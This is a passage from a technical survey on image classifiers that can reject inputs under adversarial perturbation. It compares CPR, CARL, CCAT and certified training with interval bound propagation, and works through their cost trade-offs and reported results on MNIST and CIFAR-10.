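Using fewer steps would save time, but the search would find fewer changes of class. Chen and colleagues found that more steps or a larger radius improved results at $\alpha = 0$ but could make them worse at large $\alpha$, as expected if the system rejects more inputs. They tried 5, 10 and 15 steps on the colour images and 10, 20 and 30 on MNIST, and the gains from extra steps soon became small.

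### What the search can miss

If PGD finds a change of class, the boundary is within the rejection radius. If it finds none, the boundary may still be within that radius, because PGD may have stopped at a local maximum of the loss or the gradients may have been uninformative. CPR therefore never rejects an input that the ideal rule would accept, but it may accept inputs that the ideal rule would reject.

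This affects only one half of the proof. Every rejection by CPR still means that the boundary is within $\delta\varepsilon$, so the limit on harmful rejections stands. The argument about accepted wrong answers fails, because acceptance no longer shows that all the surrounding points have the same class. All that remains is that an accepted wrong answer is also a wrong answer by the base classifier, somewhere within $\varepsilon$. The radius in the bound then becomes

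$$\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\}.$$

CPR is therefore no worse than its base classifier for $\alpha$ up to $1-\delta$, however badly the search performs. But it improves on the base classifier only if PGD finds the boundary around the inputs that an attacker chooses. An attacker who knows about the test will look for misclassified inputs that pass it, so PGD's success on randomly chosen images is weak evidence that it will succeed on those inputs.

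An exact search is not a realistic alternative. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding exactly whether a common type of network keeps the same answer throughout a given radius is NP-complete, which rules it out for real-time use on networks of practical size.

An option that takes less computation is to find a radius within which the class provably cannot change. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) does this with a limit on how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes. The system calculates the highest score that a rival class could reach within the radius and rejects the input if that score would beat the predicted class. It never accepts an input too close to the boundary, and the check adds almost no computation to a prediction. However, the computed radius is usually smaller than the true distance,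 so the system also rejects some inputs that are far enough away. The part of the proof about rejections therefore does not hold for this check, though the part about accepted wrong answers does. The network also needs special training, because the limit is far too loose to be useful for an ordinary network.

Even a perfect search would leave some errors, because an answer can be stable but wrong. Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 base classifier misclassified 22.9% of clean images. The system still accepted wrong answers on 7.0% of clean images with a threshold of 4/255, and on 2.6% with a threshold of 8/255.

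### Whether to learn the reject region

Laidlaw and Feizi had CARL learn the reject region partly for speed and a simpler boundary, and partly because they suspected that a single threshold would not suit every part of the input space. The errors on clean images give some support to learning the region. One CARL network classified 64.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and accepted wrong answers on 1.3%, compared with 7.0% for the margin baseline at a similar accuracy. CARL rejected slightly more images than the baseline, but not nearly enough to explain the whole difference.

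They also argued for learning the rejection region because a system should reject inputs unlike its training data, which need not be near a boundary. But in their tests on CIFAR-10, the margin baseline rejected 94% of pure-noise images at a threshold of 4/255 and all of them at 8/255. CARL's rejection of noise is therefore a weak argument for learning the region.

CPR is the better choice when it is important not to reject small perturbations. If the base classifier is correct everywhere within some distance of an image, CPR returns the right class for all perturbations up to that distance minus the rejection radius. CARL has no comparable property, because its training does not penalize rejecting perturbed images. An operator can also change CPR's rejection radius without retraining, whereas changing the balance in CARL requires training a new network with a different weight $\lambda$.

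Only CPR's base network is independent of the rejection loss, because the choice of radius still favours some users over others. With $\delta = 0.18$, the bound is equally good for every step loss that ends at or before $0.65\varepsilon$, but with $\delta = 0.33$ this holds only up to $0.33\varepsilon$. The operator of a CPR system therefore still needs a rough idea of which rejections matter, though a much less exact one than a designer who builds the loss into training.

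Most of the robustness also has to come from the base classifier, which still needs a boundary far from every training image. CARL was meant to ease that difficulty. At small $\alpha$, the theorem requires robustness only up to 0.2 on MNIST, yet Chen and colleagues trained their base networks at the full budget of 0.3. Training at a smaller radius might leave some capacity for clean accuracy, but it would also bring the boundary closer to the training images and could lead to more rejections.

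Chen and colleagues did not include CARL in their comparison, so it is hard to say which approach is better overall. Recent work suggests that fast learned detectors are still hard to make robust. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep an ordinary classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the correct class of attacked images. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. This takes one forward pass through each network, or about 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

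When they attacked both networks together within 8/255, the system accepted about 57% of the perturbed CIFAR-10 images that fooled the classifier. It accepted about 96% of such images under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a type of attack not used in training. These percentages are not directly comparable with CPR's error rates, because the percentages exclude images on which the attack failed to fool the classifier.

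## Setting the balance between accepting and rejecting

Every method so far has at least one number that determines how readily the system rejects. Some of these, such as the weight on perturbed images in CARL or the exponent in CCAT's target, are set before training, and changing them requires training a new network. The builder can adjust a confidence threshold or a rejection radius after training, using held-out data.

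### The weight on perturbed images

CARL's training loss is the cross-entropy on clean images plus $\lambda$ times a loss on perturbed ones. Laidlaw and Feizi trained four CIFAR-10 networks with the sum loss and different values of $\lambda$. The last column of the table gives the share of images for which at least one of their six attacks produced a wrong answer that was accepted.

| λ | Clean, classified correctly | Clean, rejected | Clean, misclassified | Accepted errors under attack |
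|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 58.2% | 41.3% | 0.5% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 1 increases rejections of clean inputs by 26.3 points and reduces misclassifications of them by 12.4 points, so nearly half of the extra rejections replace wrong answers. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 4 increases clean rejections by 4 points but reduces clean misclassifications by only 0.1, so almost all the extra rejections replace right answers. The only real benefit of this second increase is a 6.2-point drop in accepted errors under attack.

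The same $\lambda$ can have very different effects with different losses. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the network trained with the product loss rejected 34.3% of clean images, compared with 3.7% for the sum loss. The rejection rate can also change abruptly with $\lambda$. An operator willing to reject 10% of clean images would find no suitable network in the table and would have to train more networks with $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1.

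With the product loss on MNIST, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 left clean rejections at 0.2% and accepted errors under attack between 6% and 7%. At $\lambda = 4$, clean rejections rose to 2.8% and accepted errors fell to 3.4%. The sum-loss results on MNIST are less useful because the published figures for $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 16$ are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

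The three-term loss has two weights, $\lambda_1$ on the term that allows rejection and $\lambda_2$ on the clean term. Its inventors always set $\lambda_1$ to 1. They set $\lambda_2$ to 2 on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10, because training on bounds makes high clean accuracy hard to reach. Chen and colleagues trained with PGD instead and got better results with both weights at 1 than with $\lambda_2$ at 2 or more. The weights will therefore probably need retuning if the method for finding perturbed images during training changes.

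### Choosing a network from its costs

The operator can compare trained networks by their average cost per input. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, rejecting a clean input costs $c$, and rejecting an attacked input is free. If a share $q$ of inputs is attacked, the average cost is

$$(1-q)(w + c\,r) + q\,v,$$

where $w$ is the share of clean inputs the system misclassifies, $r$ the share it rejects, and $v$ the share of accepted errors under attack. For the network with $\lambda = 2$, with $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, this gives $0.99 \times (0.005 + 0.1 \times 0.413) + 0.01 \times 0.201 \approx 0.048$. The next table applies the formula to several of Laidlaw and Feizi's systems. The last row is for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which was right on 95.2% of clean images, on the assumption that every attack on it succeeds.

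| System (1% of inputs attacked) | Cost if c = 0.1 | Cost if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1/2 | 0.150 | 0.164 |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 1 | 0.051 | 0.170 |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 2 | 0.048 | 0.211 |
| CARL, sum loss, λ = 4 | 0.050 | 0.230 |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1/4 | 0.087 | 0.153 |
| CARL, product loss, λ = 1/2 | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| Margin baseline, threshold 4/255 | 0.102 | 0.221 |
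| Ordinary network, no rejection | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Which of the four sum-loss networks has the lowest total penalty depends on $c$, the penalty for rejecting a clean input. The best choice is $\lambda = 4$ for $c$ below about 0.04, $\lambda = 2$ up to 0.13, $\lambda = 1$ up to 0.48, and $\lambda = 1/2$ above that. Some of the differences between networks are small enough that retraining might reverse them.

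With so few attacks, the choice depends almost entirely on clean inputs. At $c = 0.1$, moving from $\lambda = 1/2$ to $\lambda = 2$ lowers the average penalty per input by about 0.102. Only 0.0035 of that comes from better resistance to attack, and the rest comes from replacing wrong answers on clean images with rejections, which carry a smaller penalty. The assumption that rejecting attacked inputs carries no penalty also matters little here, because even a penalty of 0.5 for each would add at most 0.005 to the average.

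In the last row, the ordinary network's cost at $c = 0.5$ is about a third of that of the best CARL network in the table, even though the ordinary network has no defence. At $c = 0.1$ its cost is only slightly higher than CARL's, and a confidence threshold would probably lower its cost on clean images. If all mistakes have equal cost, CARL becomes worthwhile at $c = 0.5$ only when attacks make up at least about 16% of inputs. If attacks make up only 1% of inputs, a wrong answer caused by an attacker must have at least about 19 times the cost of an ordinary mistake. Either is possible, because an attacker may repeat an attack that works, and will choose the inputs where a wrong answer does the most harm.

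The builder generally can't calculate $\lambda$ from the costs and skip the comparison. If rejecting a clean input were as bad as misclassifying it, the error that CARL is meant to reduce would match the operator's cost at $\lambda = q/(1-q)$, or about 0.01 for a 1% attack rate. This no longer works when rejecting a clean input is less costly, because CARL has no separate weight for such rejections. *ATRO* includes the rejection cost $c$ in its loss, so the builder can train with the operator's own figure, provided that rejecting an attacked input has the same cost as rejecting a clean one. However, *ATRO*'s theory covers two classes, and extending it to more requires heuristics, so with ten classes the builder would still have to check the result.

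### Controls that depend on perturbation size

CCAT's exponent $\rho$ determines how quickly the target for the correct class fades, and the threshold determines how far it may fade before the system rejects. The builder has to consider them together. With $K$ classes and a threshold $\theta$ on the highest class probability, a network that fits its targets perfectly accepts perturbations up to

$$r = \varepsilon\left[1-\left(\frac{K\theta-1}{K-1}\right)^{1/\rho}\right].$$

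For ten classes and a threshold of 0.6, this distance is $0.057\varepsilon$ with $\rho = 10$, $0.18\varepsilon$ with $\rho = 3$ and $0.44\varepsilon$ with $\rho = 1$. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a change of one colour step is $0.125\varepsilon$, so the builder would need a $\rho$ of about 4.4 or less to accept it. The threshold depends on how confident the trained network is on clean images, so the builder has to guess it before training and check the guess afterwards.

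The inner radius $\alpha\varepsilon$ in a two-radius objective is easier to choose because it is the distance within which the user wants perturbed inputs classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.125 to cover one colour step.

### Setting a threshold on held-out images

After training, a system with a rejection score still needs a cut-off. Chen and colleagues used the last 1,000 images of each test set to choose the cut-off and their other settings. They kept the images that the base classifier got right and chose the cut-off that would reject 1% of them on MNIST and 5% on SVHN and CIFAR-10. For CPR, they chose the rejection radius to meet the same limits.

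This limits how many correct answers the system rejects, but total rejections can be much higher because the classifier also tends to be unsure when it is wrong. The table shows results for clean test images, using adversarially trained networks with a confidence threshold. The split between correct and incorrect answers follows from the accuracies and rejection rates that Chen and colleagues report.

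| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without rejection | 98.81% | 92.58% | 84.84% |
| Rejected in total | 1.79% | 8.91% | 13.00% |
| Rejected, answer would have been right | 1.04% | 4.93% | 6.06% |
| Rejected, answer would have been wrong | 0.75% | 3.98% | 6.94% |
| Accuracy on accepted images | 99.55% | 96.22% | 90.55% |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold rejected nearly half of the images the classifier would have got wrong, which raised accuracy on accepted images from 84.8% to 90.6%. These images made up more than half of all rejections. An operator who hires people to review rejected images should therefore plan for the total rejection rate of 13%, not the 5% in the calibration rule.

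The network also rejected too many right answers. The 6.06 points amount to 7.1% of the images it would have classified correctly, and the target was 5%. The validation set contained about 850 such images, so chance would usually produce an error of less than 1.5 points. The reason for the larger error is unclear, and the other networks in the table came much closer to their targets. On MNIST, the 1% rule depends on the ten or so least confident right answers, so anyone who needs a precise rejection rate would want far more than 1,000 images.

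A fixed rejection rate also ignores how bad a rejection is compared with an error. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the threshold prevented 6.94 errors per 100 images and rejected 13, so it helped only if a rejection was less than about 0.53 times as bad as an error. The limit was 0.45 on SVHN and 0.42 on MNIST. If a rejection is half as bad as an error ($c = 0.5$), the rule would have done more harm than good on clean images from SVHN and MNIST.

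### CPR's radius and step count

Chen and colleagues tried CPR with radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on MNIST, and 0.004, 0.005, 0.0055 and 0.006 on the colour images. A larger radius helped at $\alpha = 0$ and hurt at large $\alpha$, as extra steps did, and it led to more rejections of clean images.

Chen and colleagues concluded that a wide range of settings works well and that choosing them is easy. This is more convincing for MNIST than for the colour images, where the radii covered only a narrow range. Their theorem implies that, with a perfect search, moving from the smallest of those radii to the largest would reduce the equivalent attack on the base classifier only from 7.0/255 to 6.5/255 at $\alpha = 0$. The experiment therefore shows little about how the curve would change at a radius like Laidlaw and Feizi's 4/255.

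Extra steps add time per image, but a larger radius does not. It therefore makes sense to first find the number of steps beyond which results barely improve, and then use the radius to set the balance.

### Why a larger reject region cannot help on both counts

The trade-off in these experiments is unavoidable if only the reject region changes. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves this for two classes. With the boundary between the classes fixed, enlarging the reject region raises the nominal error (the share of clean inputs that the system misclassifies or rejects) and lowers the adversarial error (the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and misclassifies).

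The proof follows the inputs that fall in the newly added part of the region. A clean input there that the system used to classify correctly becomes a rejection, which counts as an error. One that it used to misclassify was already an error and remains one. For attacked inputs, a wrong answer becomes a free rejection, and a right answer becomes a rejection that is also free. The nominal error can therefore only rise and the adversarial error can only fall, whatever the shape of the region and whatever the attacker does. (For both changes to be strict, the added part must contain some clean inputs that the system had right and some attacked inputs that it had wrong.)

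For inputs described by a single number, Al Makdah and colleagues also derived a condition for the best region. Moving an edge slightly outwards must reduce the adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error, whichever edge is moved. If one edge offered a better rate, the builder could improve the region by extending it there and shrinking it elsewhere.

The paper's example has two equally common classes with exponential distributions. Their rates are 1.5 and 0.5, which an attack changes to 1.2 and 0.7. The two clean densities are equal at about 1.10. With the class boundary there and no rejection, the nominal error is 0.31 and the adversarial error is 0.40. When the system starts rejecting inputs around the boundary, each added point of nominal error removes about 1.1 points of adversarial error. This reduction shrinks as the rejection region grows, reaching 0.7 points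 at both edges when the system rejects everything between 0.51 and 1.76. The nominal error is then 0.53 and the adversarial error is 0.21.

The theorem depends on counting the rejection of a clean input as a full error. With the CIFAR-10 confidence threshold above, the nominal error rose from 15.2% to 21.2%, but the share of clean images that got a wrong answer fell from 15.2% to 8.2%. An operator for whom rejections do little harm would consider that an improvement on both clean and attacked inputs.

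It also does not cover moving the class boundary at the same time, which Al Makdah and colleagues leave as an open question. CARL does this, and its MNIST results suggest that it can help. Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarially trained network without rejection had a nominal error of 1.6% and an adversarial error of 8.0%. A CARL network with the sum loss and $\lambda = 4$ had 1.3% and 4.8%, although the two adversarial errors were measured with different sets of attacks.

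Al Makdah and colleagues also tested confidence thresholds on MNIST, using four classifiers with different limits on how fast their outputs could change with the input. The same trade-off appeared with all ten classes. With the tightest limit, the reject region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1. With the loosest, it grew slowly up to a threshold of 0.95 and then quickly spread over the whole input space. For such a network, most of the useful thresholds lie between 0.95 and 1, so a small error in the threshold can have a large effect.

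### Signs of a bad setting

A network may learn never to use its reject output, which is easy to overlook because the system can still classify reasonably well. When Chen and colleagues trained with the three-term loss, the network rejected 0.00% of clean images on MNIST and SVHN. Its total robust loss on MNIST was 0.135 under every rejection loss they tried, so its robustness curve was practically flat, like that of a classifier with no reject option. Even an attack that directly raised the reject output's probability added almost no failures.

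The weights are a plausible cause. In the earlier example of an image with probability 0.1 on the correct class and 0.6 on rejection, $\lambda_1$ would have to be above 1.8 before the reject term outweighed the robust term and training pushed the image towards rejection. CARL's sum-loss network with $\lambda = 1/2$, which accepted all the pure-noise images, had a milder form of the problem. Its accepted errors under attack were 55.2%, compared with 50.9% for the adversarially trained network without rejection.

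When a model has several reject outputs, the total number of rejections can look normal even if most of those outputs go unused, so the builder should count how often each one has the highest score. Baharlouei and colleagues had to correct for this problem, and found that it could come with poor accuracy on clean images and a low share of images with a proof of robustness.

The opposite fault is that an attacker can make the system reject almost anything, as with CCAT on MNIST. Rejection rates on clean images do not reveal this fault, since CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean digits and the adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold rejected 1.79%. But counting rejections of perturbations up to 0.015 as errors made CCAT fail on most digits, while it raised the other network's error only from 8.4% to 8.5%. To catch this fault before settling on a threshold, a builder has to search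 around held-out images for rejected perturbations small enough that users would consider them harmless.

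## Training for a proof of robustness

Searching for adversarial perturbations of held-out images can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a small network that still recognized an "8" under the worst perturbation of size 0.1 that PGD found in 200 steps with ten restarts. An exhaustive search within the same limit found a perturbed copy that the network labelled "2". The alternative to searching is to prove that no perturbation within the limit succeeds, and to train the network so that such a proof is feasible.

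### The condition to prove

Write $z_i(x')$ for the network's raw score for output $i$, with $y$ the correct class and $a$ the reject output. Sheikholeslami and colleagues train for the condition

$$\max\big(z_y(x'),\, z_a(x')\big) \ge z_k(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x \text{ and every wrong class } k.$$

If it holds, no perturbation within the budget can make the model accept a wrong answer, except in the case of ties. The correct class may score highest for some perturbations and the reject output for others.

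Checking such a condition exactly is intractable for large networks, so a verifier usually computes a lower bound on the left side minus the right. If the bound is zero or more for every wrong class, the image is certified. If it is negative for any of them, the image may still be safe, but it counts as a failure.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows the whole set of perturbed inputs through the network as a box, with a lowest and highest value for each neuron. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns a box with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$ into one with

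$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, applies to both ends of each interval.

Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and a budget of 0.1. The network has two hidden neurons and three outputs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$
$$z_y = h_2 - h_1, \qquad z_k = h_2 - 0.1, \qquad z_a = h_2 + h_1 - 0.15.$$

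The clean image has scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.85, so the network classifies it correctly. IBP then works as follows:

1. Each pixel has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1.
2. Before the ReLU, the first neuron has centre 0 and radius 0.2, and the second has centre 1 and radius 0.2.
3. After the ReLU, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2, and $h_2$ between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. The score $z_y$ is therefore at least 0.6, $z_a$ at least 0.65 and $z_k$ at most 1.1.

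These bounds prove nothing, since 0.6 and 0.65 are both below 1.1. They are loose because the lowest $z_y$ occurs when $h_2$ is 0.8 and the highest $z_k$ occurs when it is 1.2, and $h_2$ cannot have both values at once. Gowal and colleagues get tighter bounds by bounding the difference between two scores instead of each score separately. Here $z_y - z_k = 0.1 - h_1$, which is at least −0.1, and $z_a - z_k = h_1 - 0.05$, which is at least −0.05.

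Both bounds are still negative, because the wrong class can beat the correct class when $h_1$ is large and the reject output when $h_1$ is small. It can never beat both at once. To prove this, take a weighted average of the two differences. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so

$$\min_{h} \max\big(z_y - z_k,\; z_a - z_k\big) \;\ge\; \max_{0\le\eta\le1}\, \min_{h}\, \big[\eta\,(z_y - z_k) + (1-\eta)(z_a - z_k)\big],$$

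where $h$ ranges over the box. With $\eta = 1/2$ the average is 0.025 whatever $h_1$ is, which completes the proof.

The box also contains combinations that no allowed input can produce. For example, $h_1 = 0.2$ and $h_2 = 1.2$ would require the first pixel to be 0.7. This excess tends to grow with every layer, and in an ordinary deep network the bounds soon become useless.

### Training on the bounds

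The remedy is to put the bounds into the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which they are tight. Let $J_k$ be minus the best lower bound for wrong class $k$, or −0.025 in the example. The reject term of the three-term loss then becomes

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{J_k}\Big),$$

which is 0.68 here. The robust term uses the lowest possible lead of the correct class over every other output. If the reject output counts as a rival, those leads are −0.1 and −0.25, and the term is $\log(1 + e^{0.1} + e^{0.25}) \approx 1.22$. Each expression is an upper bound on the worst loss in the budget, so a low value is a guarantee.

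Computing the bounds takes only about two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 8.5 for adversarial training and 1.5 for ordinary training. They found that training fails unless the perturbation budget starts at zero and grows slowly. After such training, the bounds are surprisingly tight. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone could not prove robustness for 68.44% of images, and a solver that needs far more computation reduced this only to 67.96%.

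A network's robustness is hard to prove unless the network was trained to make the proof easier. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) ran a modern verifier on adversarially trained networks and could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

### Results with one reject output

The table gives CIFAR-10 results that Baharlouei and colleagues collected, converted from errors to accuracies. "Certified" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved the condition. β-CROWN is a tighter verifier, which splits the problem into cases by whether uncertain neurons are on or off, but it is too slow to use during training.

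| Budget and method | Clean accuracy | Certified | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, IBP without rejection | 49.49% | 31.56% | Right class |
| 8/255, one reject output | 44.40% | 36.37% | Right class or rejection |
| 8/255, several reject outputs, IBP | 43.28% | 38.55% | Right class or rejection |
| 8/255, several reject outputs, β-CROWN | 43.28% | 42.45% | Right class or rejection |
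| 16/255, IBP without rejection | 31.03% | 21.88% | Right class |
| 16/255, one reject output | 33.63% | 32.08% | Right class or rejection |
| 16/255, several reject outputs, IBP | 33.75% | 35.43% | Right class or rejection |
| 16/255, several reject outputs, β-CROWN | 33.75% | 37.19% | Right class or rejection |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the single reject output of Sheikholeslami and colleagues raises the share of certified images by 4.8 percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by 5.1 points. At 16/255, it raises the certified share by 10.2 points and clean accuracy by 2.6 points. This fits the idea that rejection helps most when perturbations are too large to classify, but the system at 16/255 is not of much use because it classifies only a third of clean images correctly.

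In the last two rows, the certified share is higher than the clean accuracy, which is possible because a rejected clean image counts as an error in the clean accuracy but satisfies the condition. At least 3.4% of clean images must therefore have been rejected and still certified. Under the robust error with detection, which counts a rejected clean image as a failure, the error in the last row would be at least 66.25%, not 62.81%.

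Baharlouei and colleagues' MNIST results come from a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.4, so they do not prove robustness. The attack succeeded on 6.68% of digits for IBP without rejection and 4.15% for the network with one reject output, but clean error rose from 2.27% to 4.74%.

### How the weights trade one accuracy for the other

In the three-term loss, a larger $\lambda_2$ gives more weight to clean images, so it should raise clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. Baharlouei and colleagues varied this weight between 0 and 100 to draw their trade-off curves, but they describe larger values as making networks more robust and less accurate. That does not fit their formula, so anyone reusing their settings should check which term the weight multiplies.

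The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy is not always smooth. Melis and colleagues trained classifiers that cannot reject inputs on a mixture of an IBP loss and a loss on attacked images. On TinyImageNet, a data set of small photographs in 200 classes, lowering the weight of the IBP loss raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but it collapsed once the weight fell below a certain value.

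### Several reject outputs

Baharlouei and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show the limits of a single reject output. Clean inputs cluster around 0, and adversarial inputs cluster around −10 and 10. One linear reject output can catch only one of the adversarial clusters without rejecting the clean inputs, and the detector is wrong on about a third of inputs. With a second reject output, the error falls to about 0.5%.

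They also measured how much looser the bounds get when an extra layer merges the reject outputs into one. In a test with 400 two-dimensional points, IBP certified 14 points through rejection and failed on 13 for a two-layer network with two reject outputs. For an equivalent three-layer network with one reject output, it certified 8 through rejection and failed on 21. The advantage of two reject outputs comes entirely from the proof, since the extra layer doesn't change what the network can express.

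The proof extends easily to $M$ reject outputs by using a weighted average with $M+1$ weights, one for the correct class and one for each reject output. Training is harder. In the one-dimensional example, both reject outputs can settle on the same side, and small changes to the model's weights then bring no improvement. The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where small networks improved as the number of reject outputs grew from one to four, then got worse, and did worse with ten than with one.

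The regularization term that Baharlouei and colleagues use to spread the images across the outputs is the penalty

$$\mu \sum_m \Big[\frac{\gamma}{M+1} - \bar\eta_m\Big]_+^2,$$

where $\bar\eta_m$ is the average weight that the proofs in a batch give to output $m$, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. An output that the proofs hardly use therefore raises the loss. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, so the penalty does not undermine the guarantee. They suggest $\gamma = 0.05$ for ten classes and ten reject outputs, which, as the formula is written, requires an average weight of only about 0.5%. Even so, with the penalty the results stayed close to the best for any number of reject outputs from four to ten.

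The reported gains over a single reject output are more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the gain is 6.1 points for perturbations of size 8/255 and 5.1 points for 16/255, but only if β-CROWN verifies the new network and IBP verifies the one with a single reject output. With IBP for both, the gains are 2.2 and 3.4 points. On MNIST, with perturbations of size 0.4, the success rate of PGD against the deep network fell only from 4.15% to 3.91%.

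The CIFAR-10 figures are also inconsistent. An attack cannot succeed on a certified image, so at 8/255 it should succeed on at most 57.55% of images. Yet Baharlouei and colleagues list a PGD success rate of 60.29% for a network with nearly the same clean accuracy. The PGD figure for the single-output network also equals its certified error, 63.63%. The two tables may describe different training runs, or certified figures may have ended up in the PGD column. Either way, the 57.55% figure needs some caution.

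### Where the figures stand in 2026

Those 2023 results appear to be the latest certified ones for a jointly trained classifier and detector. Certified classifiers without rejection have improved since. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues certify the right class for 35.84% of images with 53.69% clean accuracy. They also list 40.39% and 54.84% for SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its scores can change. SortNet thus comes within about two points of the best joint result while guaranteeing the right class, and its clean accuracy is 11.6 points higher. (A comparison at equal budgets is hard on the classifier, since Tramèr showed that detection at $\varepsilon$ corresponds to classification at $\varepsilon/2$.)

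In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, even plain IBP now reaches 35.28% certified and 48.51% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is only a point below the certified share with one reject output, and its clean accuracy is four points higher. Better training of the classifier alone might therefore have achieved much of what the reject output seemed to add at this budget.

Certified training still lowers clean accuracy a great deal on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues used as a teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy, almost 20 points more than the certified network trained from it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports that the best accuracy from certified training on CIFAR-10 is typically half that of ordinary training. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, Melis and colleagues certify 93.98% of digits, with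 clean accuracy only 0.6 points below the teacher's.

Most recent work on rejection has taken other approaches. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a network to stay confident under harmless perturbations and become uncertain under those that cause errors, but it trains on attacked images and offers no proof. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) certifies that a detector will warn about every harmful version of an image that an attacker can make by altering a patch of it.

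*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a detector to a pre-trained classifier and measures perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. If the network's scores can change only at a limited rate, an input that has just crossed a decision boundary cannot score much higher for its new class than for the others, so the system can reject inputs whose top score leads by only a small margin. When this limit is known, as in SortNet, the detector rejects every successful attack within the perturbation budget.

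Standard networks have no useful known limit, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one near each input. They report that their detectors rejected every successful attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network and that 62% to 82% of those attacks were also certified. However, checking whether the estimate was high enough requires the clean original. The 62% to 82% figure also covers only the attacks they ran, not every perturbation around an image, so it can't be compared with the certified shares above. One of the detectors rejected 93.6% of clean images at a budget of 0.5, which adversarial training of the classifier lowered to 32.2%.

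### What a certificate leaves unproved

A certificate holds for one norm and one budget. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 does not cover an attacker who rotates the image, or one with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, who could change a single value by more than 120 of the 255 steps. The certified share is measured on test images whose correct classes are known. An operator who receives a new input can't tell whether it is a perturbed copy of an image that would have been certified.

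Like the robust error with detection, the condition that joint methods prove allows a network to reject every perturbed copy of an image, however slight the change. To rule this out, a verifier would have to prove two statements for each image:

$$z_y(x') > z_i(x') \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ within } \alpha\varepsilon \text{ and every other output } i, \text{ including } a,$$
$$\max\big(z_y(x'), z_a(x')\big) > z_k(x') \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ and every wrong class } k.$$

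The first line is an ordinary robustness certificate at the smaller radius, with rejection treated as another wrong class. The second is the condition that Baharlouei and colleagues check, apart from ties. The share of images for which at least one proof fails is an upper bound on the robust error with rejection at $\alpha$, the measure that Chen and colleagues proposed.

In the two-pixel example, the correct class leads the reject output by $0.15 - 2h_1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, $h_1$ is at most 0.02, so its lead is at least 0.11 over the reject output and at least 0.08 over the wrong class, and both statements hold. At $\alpha = 0.5$, $h_1$ can reach 0.1, so the system rejects some perturbations inside the inner radius. Both statements hold only when $\alpha$ is below 0.375.

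The extra proof looks feasible because bounds are much tighter at small radii. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the inner radius is 2/255, where Melis and colleagues certify the right class for 65.08% of images. But that network was trained only for the smaller radius, and a joint system would need a single set of weights that satisfies both statements. One could train for this by computing the robust term's bound at $\alpha\varepsilon$ and the reject term's bound at $\varepsilon$. This would also keep the robust term from requiring the right class for the largest perturbations.

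## Testing against attackers who know the detector

CARL, CCAT and CPR have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for each is that the attacks tried against it failed. That evidence is only as strong as the attacks. Several times, researchers have reported that a detector catches nearly every attack, and others have then beaten it with an attack designed for it.

### Ten broken detectors

Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, including detectors by Metzen et al. and Grosse et al. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained weights. Their attack looks for the input closest to the original that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class, so they could measure a defence by how much it increases that distance.

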